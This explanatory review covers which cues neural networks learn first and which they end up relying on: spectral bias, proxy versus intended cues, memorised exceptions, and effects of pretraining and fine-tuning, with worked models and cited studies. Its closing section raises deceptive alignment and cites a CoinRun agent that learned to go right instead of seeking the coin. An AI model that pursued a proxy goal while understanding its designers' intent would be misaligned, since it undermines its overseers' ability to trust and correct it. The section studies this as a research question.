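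Something similar can happen with real images. *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network* (2024) describes networks trained on MNIST from large starting weights. These networks first fitted misleading high frequencies instead of low ones. The high frequencies appeared only because the training set was a sparse sample. Test accuracy rose much later, and researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Networks with default starting weights showed no delay, but they were also trained with a different optimizer, so starting weights may not account for the whole difference.

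However, the starting function may matter less than the architecture. Teney and colleagues took ReLU-type networks, which favour simple functions, and started them from weights that computed a complex function. Training did not lead to complex solutions. Large weights probably disturb spectral bias most in networks whose activations become sharper as their inputs grow.

### What sets the order

These cases fit the earlier conclusion that frequency matters only through how fast a network learns each component. The data and the architecture set these speeds, and the loss and the optimizer can rescale them. Even when a network generally learns low frequencies faster, the order need not hold throughout training. *Is the Frequency Principle always valid?* (2025) finds that some high-frequency components can converge faster than low ones while the overall error is still large.

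The spectral bias of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) depends on their input data. These networks replace each weight with an adjustable curve made of pieces that, like the Hat function, each affect only a short range of inputs. In theory, they have little spectral bias when their inputs are independent. Zeng, Wang and Wang (2026) found in *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* that the bias returned when the inputs were successive values of a time series, and grew as those values became more strongly correlated.

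For example, if two inputs each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, their sum and difference are the two modes of the data, with eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1. A linear model then learns 19 times faster from the sum, which reflects slow changes in the series, than from the difference, which reflects fast ones. When Zeng and colleagues transformed the inputs to remove most of the correlation, the same network's preference for low frequencies became much weaker.

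This also explains why the order is so common in practice. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, and the usual activations, layer normalisation, residual connections and small starting weights all favour simple functions or learning in stages. Muon with large batches is probably the most important exception for current AI systems, because developers already use Muon to train large models and often use large batches to speed up training.

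## Whether the cue learned first is the one the network ends up using

The cue a network learns first is not necessarily the one that determines its output after training when the two cues disagree. Even a linear classifier with two inputs can show this.

Let $y=\pm1$ be the label and $a=\pm1$ a proxy that agrees with it with probability $p$. The input is

$$x=(b_c\,y,\;b_s\,a),$$

where $b_c$ is the strength of the intended cue and $b_s$ that of the proxy. For the birds, the first input stands for shape, which always gives the right answer, and the second for the background, which is stronger because it fills more of the picture. The classifier's score is $w_cb_cy+w_sb_sa$. Multiplying the score by the correct label gives the margin $m$, which is positive when the classifier is right. Training minimises the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding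 the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use this task to ask why classifiers rely on proxies even when the intended cue is perfectly reliable and easy to learn.

If both weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent moves them in the direction

$$\mathbb E[yx]=\big(b_c,\;b_s(2p-1)\big).$$

With $b_c=1$, $b_s=1.5$ and $p=0.95$, the direction is $(1,\,1.35)$, so the proxy gets the larger weight even though it is wrong in one example out of twenty. The margin is proportional to $1+1.35\times1.5\approx3.0$ when the cues agree and to $1-1.35\times1.5\approx-1.0$ when they conflict, so the classifier gets the conflicting examples wrong.

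Fazla and Hashemi (2026) prove in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* that very wide networks with a nearly fixed kernel behave similarly. Early in training, these networks misclassify conflicting examples if $\beta_s(2p-1)>\beta_c$, where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the two cues. This matches the two-input model if strength is the square of $b$, because a larger input both makes its weight change faster and increases that weight's effect on the score. Fazla and Hashemi also trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, and tested it on the bird and the background separately. Its response to the background alone levelled off much sooner than its response to the bird alone.

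### After the first step

Write $u=w_cb_c$ and $v=w_sb_s$ for what each cue contributes to the score. The margin is $u+v$ when the cues agree and $u-v$ when they conflict. In continuous time, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{du}{dt}=b_c^2\big[pE_++(1-p)E_-\big],\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=b_s^2\big[pE_+-(1-p)E_-\big],$$

where $E_+=1/(1+e^{u+v})$ and $E_-=1/(1+e^{u-v})$ measure the remaining error on agreeing and conflicting examples. As the agreeing examples become easy, $E_+$ shrinks, and the few conflicting examples supply more of the gradient. They push the intended cue's weight up and the proxy's weight down.

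| Time | Intended cue, $u$ | Proxy, $v$ | Margin when cues agree | Margin when cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 | −0.5 |
| 17 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

(With a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps.)

The classifier gets 95% of examples right from the first step until about time 17, and all of them after that. The proxy's contribution then settles at $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\approx1.47$, while the contribution of the intended cue keeps growing roughly as the logarithm of time. The direction of the weights therefore approaches one that gives the proxy no weight. This is the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

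The proxy's contribution shrinks extremely slowly, falling to a tenth of the intended cue's only after more than five million units of time. Nagarajan and colleagues call the cause of this delay a statistical skew. The weight left on the proxy does no harm on examples like those in training, but an unusually strong proxy could still change the network's answer. At time 100, a background 2.3 times as strong as any in the training set would be enough to change it.

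If $p=1$, the training data contain no conflicting examples to correct the classifier. The weights grow in the fixed ratio $1:1.5$, and the classifier gets every conflicting example wrong, however long it trains. It relies more on the proxy even though it didn't learn the proxy first, since both weights grow together from the start. With $p=0.95$, the classifier relies more on the proxy early in training, but later relies more on the other cue.

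### Stopping early and memorising the exceptions

Training may end before the network switches from the proxy to the intended cue. If the classifier is stopped at time 10, it still relies on the proxy. If the proxy agrees with the label 99% of the time instead of 95%, the switch comes at about time 115, roughly seven times later. Measuring accuracy on new data of the same kind won't reveal this reliance on the proxy, because accuracy stays at 95% or 99% until the switch.

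A classifier that memorises exceptions to the proxy can keep relying on the proxy however long it trains. Suppose that each training example has an extra, private input that is nonzero only for that example, much like the nearly unique coordinates in the proof by Nakkiran and colleagues. In a photograph, it might be an odd pattern of leaves. The classifier can fit an exception by putting weight on its private input, which doesn't help with new examples. The table gives the result of endless training when the private inputs have size 10, with scores scaled so that the smallest training margin is 1.

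| Training examples | Exceptions | Intended cue, $u$ | Proxy, $v$ | New example with conflicting cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.43 | Wrong |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.04 | Right |

The changeover comes at about 240 examples. Memorising each exception takes a separate weight, so memorising 500 takes far more weights than memorising five, while a single weight on the intended cue is enough to fit them all.

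Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, found the same contrast using many noisy inputs instead of the private ones. In their simulation, the proxy agreed with the label in 90% of training examples. Without the noisy inputs, the model learned the proxy first, then switched to the intended cue and correctly classified new examples where the two conflicted. When the noisy inputs were included, the model fitted the training data perfectly but kept following the proxy. Bayat and colleagues also prove that a linear classifier follows the proxy on almost every new example if there are enough noisy inputs and the proxy is strong enough.

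Nagarajan and colleagues describe a related effect, which they call a geometric skew. Fitting a few exceptions individually requires smaller weights than fitting a whole training set without the proxy, so the maximum-margin classifier uses the proxy for the majority. They tested this on features of MNIST digits, with an added two-valued input, like a background colour. The digit features alone could separate the classes, but the more often the colour agreed with the label in training, the worse the classifier did when they reversed the colours.

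There is some evidence of this in larger networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorisation of minority examples to a small set of neurons, and links it to high training accuracy but poor test accuracy on minority examples. Bayat and colleagues designed a training method that detects memorisation using a helper model's predictions on examples the helper hasn't trained on. On CelebA, it raised the lowest accuracy for any group of faces from 47% to about 90%. But the method also gives more weight to examples the helper gets wrong, so the gain doesn't prove that memorisation caused the low accuracy.

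### Varying complexity and reliability

In the two-input model, the cues differ in strength but are equally simple. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) also varied complexity in *Complexity Matters*. Each cue was either a parity or a staircase function reduced to a yes-or-no answer, and each used a separate group of random bits. The intended cue always gave the label, and the proxy usually involved fewer bits. Their two-layer networks trained on new examples at every step, so they couldn't memorise exceptions.

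The network took longer to learn the intended cue when the proxy was simpler or more reliable, though even a proxy almost as complex as the intended cue caused a delay. Reliability had little effect until it passed a threshold, after which the effect was large. But the network eventually fitted the intended cue perfectly, even with a proxy that agreed with the label 99% of the time.

The delay follows from how little error the proxy leaves. Suppose that a network has learned everything the proxy can tell it and nothing else. Its margin is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ when the proxy is right, and the same with a minus sign when it is wrong. The remaining error is then $1-p$ on agreeing examples and $p$ on conflicting ones, so the gradient for the intended cue is proportional to

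$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p).$$

With an uninformative proxy it would be $\tfrac12$. The proxy therefore multiplies the learning speed by $4p(1-p)$, which is about a fifth for $p=0.95$ and a twenty-fifth for $p=0.99$. With a simpler proxy, the network reaches this point sooner, which lengthens the delay. When Qiu and colleagues limited the data, the slower learning also worsened final performance.

The network did not always learn one cue before the other. When the proxy was a 4-bit parity and the intended cue a 10-bit parity, it learned the proxy before making any progress on the intended cue, but when the cues were staircases of 7 and 14 bits, it learned both at the same time. So methods that look for exceptions by checking which examples an early checkpoint gets wrong worked on the parities but failed on the staircases. There, the examples they flagged overlapped poorly with the true exceptions,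 and giving those examples more weight did not help.

Networks also kept the proxy after learning the intended cue, much as image classifiers keep their early linear part. Qiu and colleagues found that the two cues occupied largely separate sets of neurons. The proxy's neurons stayed strong for the rest of training when $p$ was high, even with a penalty on large weights, but faded when $p$ was about 0.6. The two-input model gives the same pattern, with a final proxy contribution of 1.47 for $p=0.95$ and 0.20 for $p=0.6$. Retraining just the last layer on balanced data reduced the weights from the proxy's neurons and made the network follow the intended cue more often, so a network can retain a cue without using it to determine its output.

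*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, or how reliable it is, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract and use it. It finds that networks can favor a more available cue over a more predictive one, and that image models rely on proxies more than the statistics of their data justify. In the paper's theoretical analysis, this bias is inevitable for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs but not for a linear network, so the two-input model may understate the problem.

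A cue's availability and its reliability are hard to separate in practice. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, the measured availability of a proxy rose when the proxy agreed more often with the true label. A network may therefore learn a cue quickly partly because the cue is reliable.

### How strongly a network represents each cue

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) removed the competition between cues by giving each one its own output, then measured how much of the variation in a layer's activity each cue accounted for.

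They first trained networks to output one input bit and the parity of four others. The networks learned the single bit almost at once and the parity much later, and eventually got both right every time. But the single bit accounted for far more of the networks' activity, and its share kept growing while they were learning the parity.

To test whether learning order caused this, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the parity first. The gap narrowed, but the single bit still dominated. They also counted activity related to any pattern of the four parity bits, since a network can compute a parity through many intermediate steps. By that measure, the gap disappeared when networks learned the parity first. Learning order explains part of the difference, and the rest seems to come from the many ways to represent a complicated feature.

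The results were less regular for images. Lampinen and colleagues trained convolutional networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. All the networks learned colour fastest and shape slowest. Networks without residual connections represented colour most strongly, but ResNets, which have them, ended up representing shape most strongly even though they learned it slowest.

This bias towards shape depended on the task. When the images contained three objects and the questions had only two possible answers, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. The measurements also can't show which cue would determine the network's answer if colour and shape competed for a single label. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier experiments with such competition, in which colour tended to dominate.

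### How much data a complex cue needs

The compression account that Marty and colleagues give in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* concerns the number of training examples rather than the number of steps. Let $L$ be the number of bits needed to describe a rule, and $\ell$ the average number of bits needed to correct its predictions on each example. Describing the labels of $N$ examples takes $L+N\ell$ bits in total. A complex rule gives the shorter description once

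$$N>\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}}{\ell_{\text{simple}}-\ell_{\text{complex}}}.$$

Suppose the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the simple one and is always right. If the simple rule is right 75% of the time, correcting its errors takes 0.81 bits per example, so the complex rule gives a shorter total description after about 1,230 examples. The threshold rises to about 3,500 examples if the simple rule is right 95% of the time, and to about 12,400 if it is right 99% of the time. If the simple rule is always right, the complex rule never gives a shorter total description.

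Marty and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits that the network had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). In one version, the digit's shape always predicted the class, and its colour predicted it 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when they were trained on few examples and on shape when they were trained on many.

In the other version, the complex cue was a proxy. The label matched the digit's shape only 85% of the time. Colour alone did not predict the label, but each image also carried one of 100 small watermarks, which indicated whether red stood for low or high. A network that memorised the watermarks could combine them with the colour and predict every training label. Networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data, then moved to the watermarks as the training set grew, so more data made them less reliable on images without watermarks. A preference for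 simple cues can therefore keep a network from relying on a proxy when the proxy is the more complex cue.

Across many settings of reliability and complexity, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This is weaker evidence for the compression theory than the high correlation suggests, because Marty and colleagues estimated the length of each rule from how many examples the same kind of network needed to learn it when no other cue was useful. They therefore predicted competition between two cues from how quickly the network learned each one separately. The result is useful, but networks could produce it without behaving like optimal compressors.

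The theory also predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed gradually, presumably because they could rely partly on both cues at once. The tests covered only small fully connected networks and cues that were easy to separate. Training stopped once progress became slow, which may have favoured the cue learned faster in some runs.

### Parity cues and the training budget

More data doesn't always help a network learn the complex cue. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared fully connected networks with small transformers on tasks built from parities. Each cue had its own string of bits, about half of which mattered. Paren made a cue harder by lengthening its string, and less reliable by changing its answer in a fixed share of examples.

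One experiment paired an 8-bit cue that was right 85% of the time with a second cue that ranged from 6 to 12 bits in length and from 50% to 100% in reliability. Both kinds of network learned to use the more reliable cue in every case, as long as they had at least 80,000 training examples. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding that networks use the more reliable cue if they have enough data.

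Another experiment gave networks one perfect cue and five easy ones that were each right 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted their training data almost perfectly, apparently by memorising what the easy cues left unexplained, but they generally failed to learn the perfect cue once it had 10 bits or more. When each easy cue had only two bits, the networks learned perfect cues of up to 12 bits. The simplest easy cues were therefore the least harmful here, whereas Qiu and colleagues found that simpler ones caused longer delays. It isn't clear why the results differ, because the two experiments differ in many ways, including the number of easy cues and the amount of data.

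Paren then replaced the 8,000 examples with an unlimited supply, which made memorisation impossible. The fully connected networks improved, but the transformers often got worse and never learned the hardest perfect cues.

Tests with a single cue help explain this. A transformer given 80,000 examples did no better than chance on an 18-bit cue when trained for 10,000 steps, even on its training data, but learned the cue perfectly when trained for 100,000. More varied data slowed the transformers' learning, so training for a fixed number of steps could end before they learned anything complex. The compression account has no term for the number of steps, and its prediction that more data favours the complex cue holds only if training lasts long enough.

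The difference between the two architectures is less certain, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected networks and were trained with different learning rates and regularisation.

### When both cues are always right

If two cues never conflict in training, learning one can remove the error the network would have used to learn the other. Dragutinović and colleagues studied this by adding one bright pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that always identified the digit. They then tested the networks on images without the pixel and on images where it indicated the wrong digit.

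At the original pixel brightness, a network trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for much longer than one trained with Muon. By the end of training, when the shape and the pixel conflicted, the SGD network followed the shape more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. As the researchers made the pixel brighter, the Muon network came to rely on the shape more than the SGD network did.

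Dragutinović and colleagues' explanation is that SGD learns the stronger cue first, while Muon learns both together. SGD's preference helps when the pixel is faint, because the digit is then the stronger cue, but it favours the pixel when the pixel is bright. A single pixel seems simpler than a handwritten digit, yet SGD favoured it only when it was bright enough, so a cue's strength matters as well as its apparent simplicity.

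This comparison uses each network's best accuracy, at any point in training, on digits without the pixel. A developer who didn't know about the pixel would have no such test set and couldn't choose the checkpoint this way.

The best-known example of networks using one cue and ignoring the other comes from MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset that Shah and colleagues built in 2020. Each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, with 0 always next to a car and 1 always next to a truck. They trained many kinds of network on it, and all relied entirely on the digit. Swapping the digits reversed the predictions, while swapping the vehicles had no effect. In the two-input model with $p=1$, by contrast, the weaker cue keeps some weight.

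Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tested whether such networks still carry information about the vehicle, even though their answers don't depend on it. A simple classifier reading the middle layers could tell cars from trucks 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so some information survives. Yunis warns that the figure is probably too high because the classifier was nearly as large as the networks it was reading. The result also doesn't show that the networks learned about vehicles in training, because even an untrained network passes on information about its inputs. Lampinen and colleagues could read their single-bit cue from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

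Yunis also showed that this type of network can learn to use the vehicle photographs. After training one network, Yunis prevented the next from using the most important directions in the first one's weights, and repeated this many times. Later networks relied increasingly on the photographs, though they were less accurate overall. Training with Muon did not have this effect.

### When learning order predicts the winner

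The cue that a network learns first is likely to remain in charge under any of these conditions:

- The two cues agree on every training example, and the network learns one of them much faster.
- The cues sometimes conflict, but the exceptions are few enough and distinctive enough for the network to memorise.
- Training stops before the exceptions have had much effect.
- The second cue is too complex for the available data or number of steps.

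Otherwise, the network tends to switch to the more reliable cue, though it may keep the earlier one in its weights. The number of exceptions can matter more than their share of the data. In the model with private inputs, exceptions make up 5% of the data in both rows of the table, but the proxy ends up dominant with five exceptions and not with 500. Filtering a dataset until the cues almost never conflict would probably make it harder for the network to switch from the first cue.

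How quickly a network learns a cue is a poorer guide to whether it ends up using that cue when there are more than two cues. In the bird experiment described earlier, the large majority of landbirds acted as a third cue, which made the true label look easier to learn than the artificial shortcut that eventually had more influence. The measure of availability in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* can miss a shortcut that the network learns later than another one. Researchers who test checkpoints only for the cues they have thought of could therefore identify the wrong cue as the first one learned.

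## What pretraining does to the order and to the choice of cue

Most of the experiments on competing cues started from random weights, but developers usually fine-tune a network that has already been trained on a large general dataset. Such a network already computes many complicated properties of its input. A language model, for example, learns short word patterns and then longer ones well before fine-tuning begins. The results for random weights may therefore not hold for pretrained networks.

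For example, a four-bit parity is hard to learn from raw bits, but if pretraining has given the network a hidden unit that computes it, fine-tuning only has to learn one weight, from that unit to the output. The target is then linear in the network's features, although it is still far from linear in the bits.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) includes an idealised model of this situation. A language model predicts a token in an artificial sequence, and the right prediction depends on a hidden variable $h$ in the process that generated the sequence. Pretraining has produced an encoder that turns each context into a vector $\phi_h$, which depends only on $h$. The vectors for different values of $h$ are orthogonal and equally long. Fine-tuning keeps the encoder fixed and trains only the layer that turns its output into a score for each token. Working out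 one step of gradient descent gives the change in these scores:

$$\Delta f_h=\eta\,\lVert\phi_h\rVert^2\,\pi_h\,(q_h-p_h).$$

Here $\pi_h$ is the share of fine-tuning examples with hidden variable $h$, $q_h$ is the list of true token probabilities in those examples, and $p_h$ is the model's current prediction. In this formula, learning speed depends on how common $h$ is, how wrong the predictions are and how strongly the encoder represents $h$, but not on how many tokens the encoder had to combine to identify $h$. Real fine-tuning usually changes the encoder too, so this is a limiting case.

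### The same sequence of statistics, only faster

Refinetti and colleagues tested a pretrained network because they suspected that random initial weights might cause the order they had found. A unit that sums many inputs with independent random weights produces a nearly Gaussian output, which reflects little more than the means and covariances of those inputs. This could make any randomly initialized network insensitive to higher-order statistics at first. Pretrained weights are large and strongly correlated, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

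A ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet was retrained in all its layers, once on CIFAR-10 and once on each of the substitute datasets described earlier. It learned much faster than a network with random initial weights and ended up more accurate, but it went through the same sequence. Training on Gaussian images was the first to diverge from training on CIFAR-10, followed by training on GAN images and then on diffusion-model images.

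So the sequence does not require random starting weights. The experiment doesn't establish what the network carried over from ImageNet, and Refinetti and colleagues leave this open. They mention work that attributes part of the benefit of pretraining to well-chosen starting weights rather than to learned concepts. Training on the noise-like Gaussian images may also have damaged useful features that training on photographs would have preserved, which could account for some of the early difference. The test covers only one architecture and one small-image dataset, and it did not include an intended cue competing with a proxy.

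### When pretraining reverses the order

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* compares random and pretrained weights on a task with competing cues. The network had to tell dogs from cats, but 95% of the cats in the training set were dark and 95% of the dogs were light. The paper measures a cue's availability by how closely its labels align with the leading modes of the neural tangent kernel, so a network should learn a more available cue faster.

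When a ResNet18 started from random weights, coat colour was more available than species both early and late in training, and the network's test predictions depended on colour. When it started from ImageNet weights, species was more available throughout, and the predictions depended more on species. The paper attributes this to the dogs and cats in ImageNet, which meant the network could already tell them apart.

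After pretraining, a network can go through the same stages as before, perhaps faster, as in the experiment by Refinetti and colleagues. Pretraining can also change which cue is easiest, and therefore which one the network learns first, as with the dogs and cats. These results would be hard to reconcile if they came from the same task, because recognising a dog by its shape requires higher-order statistics. One possible reason for the difference is image size. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, much smaller than the photographs usually used to train networks on ImageNet, so the pretrained features may have been less useful for them.

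Pretraining on the right objects doesn't always make them more available than the shortcut. ImageNet also contains many kinds of birds, but in the same paper, the shortcut remained more available than the true label when a pretrained ResNet18 was fine-tuned on Waterbirds. Pretraining had probably made both the birds and the backgrounds easier to recognise. The shortcut also remained more available on CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair.

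The evidence that the shortcut also determined the network's final predictions is weaker. On Waterbirds, the test predictions matched the shortcut labels about 83% of the time and the true labels 82% of the time. On CelebA, the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%. The researchers had also chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the network's test predictions, which makes a close match more likely.

### Representing a property and preferring it

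The amount of pretraining affects which cue a language model tends to use. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Learning Which Features Matter* with RoBERTa, a transformer trained to fill gaps in text. They pretrained three models on each of four amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion words, and also tested the public version, which had been trained on about 30 billion words.

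They then fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes that either of two rules could separate. In one task, every sentence in the positive class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences in the other class had neither property. The verb form is a linguistic cue, because using it requires finding the main verb, and the presence of "the" is a surface cue. Pairing each of four linguistic cues with each of five surface cues gave 20 tasks. The test sentences had one property without the other, and came from different templates so that a model couldn't succeed by memorising sentence patterns.

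As a control, Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned the models on tasks with only one valid rule. Most models learned both kinds of rule, even after little pretraining. But models pretrained on less than 100 million words learned two linguistic cues poorly, one of them the presence of an adjective.

When both rules fitted the training data, only the public model often followed the linguistic one. Warstadt and colleagues then measured how strong each model's bias was by replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with exceptions to the surface rule.

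| Words of pretraining | Preference without exceptions | Share of exceptions needed for the linguistic rule to take over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | Not complete even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Mixed, often linguistic | Little or none |

The preference therefore shifted somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining, long after the models could represent most of the linguistic cues. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that pretraining teaches a model both how to compute features and which ones matter, and that learning which ones matter takes far more data.

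The amount of text may not be the only cause, because the public model had also trained on a wider range of sources. The choice of surface cue mattered too. Most models relied on the linguistic cue rather than sentence length even when the fine-tuning data contained no exceptions, but they had a strong bias towards using title case. All these results come from models that had finished five epochs of fine-tuning, so they don't show which rule a model learned first.

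### How easily a model can extract a cue

BERT, an earlier model of the same type as RoBERTa, shows that a model can represent a property without relying on it. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT labeled "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer". In its fine-tuning data, 90% of the pairs with this kind of word overlap had the label "implies". But a simple classifier can identify who did what from BERT's internal activity with over 90% accuracy.

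Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that a fine-tuned model's choice depends on how easily it can extract each cue, and on how many training examples contradict the proxy. They measured ease of extraction by description length. This involves training a copy of the model to detect the cue in a block of examples, using it to predict the next block, then retraining on all the blocks so far. The description length is the total number of bits needed to correct the predictions:

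$$\text{MDL}=\sum_i-\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $y_i$ are the labels in block $i$ and $p_{i-1}$ is the model trained on the earlier blocks. Suppose that a model guesses at random, at a cost of one bit per example, until it learns the cue and then makes no more errors. A cue that takes 100 examples to learn costs 100 bits, and one that takes 800 costs 800. Description length is therefore a measure of how quickly a pretrained model learns each cue by itself.

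Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on 20 pairs of cues and varied the share of exceptions to the proxy from 0% to 50%. The easier the intended cue was to extract relative to the proxy, the fewer exceptions a model needed before it classified nearly everything correctly (rank correlation −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5). When the intended cue was easier to extract than the proxy, the models used it even without exceptions.

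Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-2 by rewarding its responses. In three tasks with progressively harder intended cues, the model stopped being misled by the proxy when exceptions made up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts, respectively. They left out runs that failed on prompts with neither cue, so the result applies only to training that broadly succeeded.

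Both papers measured only which cue the finished model used. The description lengths show which cue a model would learn faster in isolation. This is a reasonable prediction of the order when both cues are present, but nobody checked it during fine-tuning. Lovering and colleagues also point out that they haven't shown a causal effect. They suggest testing for one by first training a model on a related task that makes the intended cue easier to extract.

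A similar rule applies to networks that start from random weights. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that when several properties predict the label, a network favours the one easiest to decode before training, sometimes over a more reliable one. In both cases, the starting weights help determine which cue is easy. Pretraining changes those weights and, according to the paper, may suppress properties that would be useful in a later task.

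A classifier trained on a network's internal activity can favor an easy property over a hard one even when the network has learned the hard one perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the internal activity of networks that had learned both an easy and a hard property. Both properties were equally predictive of the new label. When they were weakly predictive, the classifiers relied on them equally. As both became more predictive, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one.

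### Why familiar features have an advantage

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* how pretraining can favour one feature over another in diagonal linear networks. In these networks, each feature has its own path from input to output, with a weight in each of two layers, and a coefficient $\beta$ describes the feature's overall effect. After pretraining, the researchers keep the first-layer weights, reset the output weights to a size $\gamma$ and adjust the network so that its output starts at zero.

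They prove that fine-tuning ends at the solution with the smallest total penalty on the coefficients. If both layers start pretraining at the same scale, the penalty for each feature depends on

$$m=2c\left(1+\sqrt{1+(\hat\beta/c)^2}\right)+\gamma^2,$$

where $c$ measures the size of the weights before pretraining and $\hat\beta$ is the feature's coefficient after it. A larger $m$ means a lower penalty.

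Now suppose that two features agree on every fine-tuning example. Only the sum of their coefficients affects the training loss, and minimising the penalty divides that sum in proportion to $m$:

$$\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}=\frac{m_1}{m_2}.$$

With $c=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.1$, a feature with a pretrained coefficient of 1 has $m\approx2.01$, while a feature that pretraining didn't use has $m=0.014$. The fine-tuned network therefore gives the pretrained feature about 140 times as much weight. It also learns this feature faster at first, because the feature's first-layer weight starts much larger.

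This advantage depends on the new output weights. With $\gamma=10$, the values of $m$ are about 102 and 100, so the network relies on the two features almost equally. Anguita and colleagues found that the starting scales also affected how well ResNets and small transformers generalised after fine-tuning. The features interact in those networks, so the exact ratio may not hold.

The advantage of familiar features would help explain why some of a model's tendencies persist after fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ghate and colleagues in which biases introduced during pretraining persisted through fine-tuning.

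### Fine-tuning larger language models

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) looks for proxy cues in larger models, the Tülu 3 family of language models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and share the same instruction-tuning data. The models had learned several accidental patterns from those data. For example, they gave shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian, and they used a particular format for maths solutions when the request included a character's backstory. The smallest model followed such patterns most consistently, but all three sizes had clearly learned them.

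A pretrained language model can probably recognise a character's backstory immediately, whereas a network with random weights would need a lot of training to do so. This makes the backstory a simple cue for the pretrained model. Pretraining can therefore make it easier for a model to rely on an abstract proxy, as well as on the cue its designers intended.

In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned three language models on four classification datasets with misleading cues. They split the resulting change in the weights into components by singular value and kept only the largest. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, this reduced the accuracy gap caused by the misleading cue by up to a factor of five and lowered overall accuracy by less than two percentage points. They conclude that the model's response to the misleading cue is mostly in the smaller components.

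The linear networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed learn stronger components first. If the pretrained models that Sun and Troitskii studied did the same, those models would have learned the shortcut later than the rest of the task, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a simple cue. But the theory assumes small starting weights, which pretrained models don't have, and Sun and Troitskii examined the total change in the weights rather than its course over time.

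*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) provides further evidence that ease of extraction matters, though it does not test ambiguous cues. It covers ten language models and 17 relations, which are types of fact such as the capital of a country. The more linear a model's representation of a relation was before fine-tuning, the better the model generalised afterwards, with an average correlation of about 0.87. This may be because some relations are easier both to represent linearly and to generalise.

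These three papers report on models before and after fine-tuning, so they don't show which cue a model learns first. Fine-tuning runs are often short, so a researcher could save a checkpoint every few steps and test each one on examples where the cues conflict. Doing this with models pretrained on different amounts of text, like those of Warstadt and colleagues, would show whether a model pretrained on a lot of text learns the linguistic cue first or learns the surface cue first and then switches.

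## Whether the order predicts the goals a system acquires

The cues discussed so far help a network give one answer to one input. Some AI systems choose whole series of actions, and safety researchers want to know what outcomes those systems pursue. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* Researchers trained an agent, a program that acts in an environment, to collect a gold coin in the game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin.

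A system's goal here means the outcome its behaviour tends to bring about, including in new situations. The argument for predicting goals from learning order is that a system first learns an easy proxy goal, such as moving to the right, and later training builds on the proxy instead of replacing it. If so, a capable system could understand what its designers wanted and still pursue something else.

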